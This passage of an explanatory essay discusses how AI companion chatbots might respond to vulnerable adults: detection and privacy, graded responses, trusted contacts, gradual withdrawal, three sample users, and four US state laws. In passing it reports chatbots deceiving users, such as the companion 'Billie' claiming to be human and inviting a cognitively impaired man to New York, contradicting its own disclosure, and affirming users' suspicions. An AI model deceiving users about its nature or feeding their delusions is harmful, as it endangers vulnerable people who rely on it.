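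Detection also reduces everyone's privacy, because a company has to analyse a million people's intimate conversations to find the 1,500. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, especially if the company keeps a profile of each user's emotional weaknesses or uses it to make the product more engaging. A company that uses such a detector should tell users about it, keep as little data as possible, and separate the results from anything to do with sales.

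### Matching the response to the evidence

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should need stronger evidence for a more intrusive response, and that an automated flag alone shouldn't justify a drastic one. Given the figures above, for example, a chatbot that asked 9,985 contented people how they are doing would waste a minute of each person's time, but one that ended their relationships would cause a great deal of grief for no benefit.

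The table lists the main options, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Response | What it costs a user who is fine | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A question | A minute, and perhaps some irritation | Almost any sign of trouble |
| A reminder of the facts | A break in the mood | Doubt about whether the user understands what the companion is |
| Limits within the role | Part of what they asked for | Signs that something the companion does is making matters worse |
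| A message to a trusted contact | Some privacy, and possibly the contact's good opinion | Serious and immediate danger, on terms the user has agreed to |
| Refusal of a new role | The chance to have the relationship | Good evidence that the request comes from incapacity, crisis or delusion |
| Gradual withdrawal of an existing role | A relationship they rely on | Strong evidence that the role is harming this user and that milder steps have failed |

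Refusal comes before gradual withdrawal in the table because a newcomer has less to lose.

Even a mild response, such as suggesting therapy, can go wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, one woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, and she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A free helpline would have been a better suggestion. The researchers propose matching the response to the behaviour. For instance, if someone keeps letting the AI judge their relationships, the AI could ask for their view before giving its own.

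#### Limits within the role

Companies have many options between letting an AI play a romantic partner without restriction and forbidding the role. Billie could have flirted with Wongbandue without claiming to be human or inviting him to New York. A companion can also stop agreeing with a user's suspicions about their mother while remaining affectionate.

In a crisis, a chatbot can drop its role without ending the conversation. If a user wants to die so that he can join an AI wife, the chatbot has to stop speaking as the wife, because anything affectionate she says could encourage him. But it should keep talking to him as an AI, tell him plainly that there is nobody to join, and try to get him to a crisis line or another person. Shutting down the chat might take away his only conversation that night, and people can react very badly when a companion suddenly disappears.

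If the crisis has nothing to do with the companion, there is less reason for the AI to drop the role. A woman who has just lost her job and tells her AI husband that she can't go on may be more willing to ring a helpline if he is the one who asks her to. This is a guess, since no trial has tested it.

#### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone a user has asked the company to alert in an emergency. Linda Wongbandue didn't know that her husband was going to meet a chatbot, and an alert would have told her before he left. China already requires such alerts in some emergencies.

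A voluntary version is easier to defend. An adult could choose the contact while well, and decide which situations justify a message and how much it may reveal. A message such as "Please ring Daniel tonight" might be enough, without any mention of an AI boyfriend. This version meets Groll's demand for permission because the user has agreed to the alert beforehand. The user should be able to change the contact easily, because they may come to fear someone they once trusted, such as a brother.

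False alarms matter more when a company messages a friend or relative than when the chatbot asks the user a question. If the company sent a message for every flag in the example above, about nine in ten would alarm someone for nothing. It would be better for the chatbot to ask the user first, and for a trained person to read the conversation if the danger still seems serious. A stranger would then see some very private messages, so the company should tell users about this when they sign up.

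#### Gradual withdrawal

If a company has strong evidence that an AI companion's role is harming someone, it could reduce that role over several weeks. The companion might become less romantic, or be available for fewer hours, while the user makes plans to spend time with other people. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works better than a sudden ending. The MIT and OpenAI trial suggested that a colder chatbot may not suit people who are already dependent, which is a reason for caution. A company should ask the user to help plan the withdrawal, and stop if it makes things worse.

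### The same request from three adults

Three people might each type "I want you to be my partner from now on" to the same chatbot, run by a company that allows the role.

The first is a woman of 50 who has been divorced for six years, has friends and a job, and has been considering a relationship with a chatbot for months. The chatbot tells her that it is software and that the company may change or retire it. It asks what she is hoping for. She wants someone to talk to in the evenings and doesn't want to live with another man. The chatbot should agree to the relationship. It can ask her in a few months whether she is still happy with the arrangement, and it can regularly remind her that it is an AI, although this will annoy her slightly. The other measures in the table are not justified in her case.

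The second is a man whose wife died three weeks ago. He answers the question by talking about her. He is competent, but he may want something different by the spring, and he might be asking for a partner because he can't face the evening alone. The chatbot can keep him company that evening and the next without promising anything, ask who else knows how he is doing, and suggest returning to the question in a few weeks. If he replies that he has thought about it and doesn't want to wait, then under soft paternalism, the chatbot has little reason to keep refusing. It could accept and agree on a date to discuss whether the arrangement is helping. It should be slower to agree if he asks it to speak as his dead wife.

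The third is a man who answers that the chatbot is a woman the company has imprisoned, and that she will be free once they are together. The chatbot should refuse, because any form of yes would seem to confirm his belief. It should say calmly that there is no woman and no prison, without arguing over every detail. Then it should ask whether he has been sleeping, is safe and has someone who can be with him, and encourage him to see a doctor. If he plans to break into a building or hurt himself, it should direct him to emergency help, and the company should alert his trusted contact if he has named one.

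This refusal is compatible with soft paternalism, since the man is asking for something no chatbot could give him. It should also be temporary. If he recovers and asks again a year later, knowing what the chatbot is, he will be in much the same position as the divorced woman, and the company shouldn't keep refusing him because of his past illness. He might want to set some limits in advance with his doctor's help.

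All three sent the same message, and the chatbot could respond appropriately only because it asked a question and they answered honestly. Some people won't answer honestly. For example, a man who suspects that the company is listening may hide his beliefs. Others may be well when they first ask and become ill months later. The chatbot therefore has to pay attention to later conversations too, even if the person's first answer was sensible.

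### What four US states require

US state laws on companion chatbots mostly require the lighter responses. Horwitz reports that in New York a chatbot must tell people at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that it isn't a real person. The state's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, also requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

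California's Companion Chatbot Law took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a protocol to keep their companions from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They have to tell an adult that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The law requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows to be minors.

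Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in 2026, which take effect in January 2027. For adults, these laws also focus on disclosing that the companion is artificial and on responding to signs of suicide or self-harm.

None of the four states forbids adults from having AI partners or requires companies to check whether an adult is lonely, disabled or bereaved. Unlike China, they also don't require companies to alert a contact. The laws therefore fit easily with soft paternalism, and they barely restrict an adult who wants an AI husband.

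They are less successful at protecting the people in this section. California's test is based on what a reasonable person would believe, but Wongbandue needed protection because his illness had affected his reasoning. He also had a notice on his screen, at least briefly, but the chatbot contradicted it. A disclosure rule would do more for someone like him if it also required the companion to answer truthfully whenever a user sincerely asked whether it was human. For someone with the beliefs that Gavalas's family describes, the disclosure would also need to say that no conscious person is trapped inside the software. Crisis referrals might help, but Google says that Gavalas received many of them.

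It is also unclear how far these laws apply to general assistants. Gavalas and Soelberg each used one that was not sold as a companion. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in November over a 13-year-old who used Gemini. The suit includes a claim under California's companion law. If the court rules that Gemini can count as a companion chatbot, adults who treat a general assistant as a partner could gain that law's protections.
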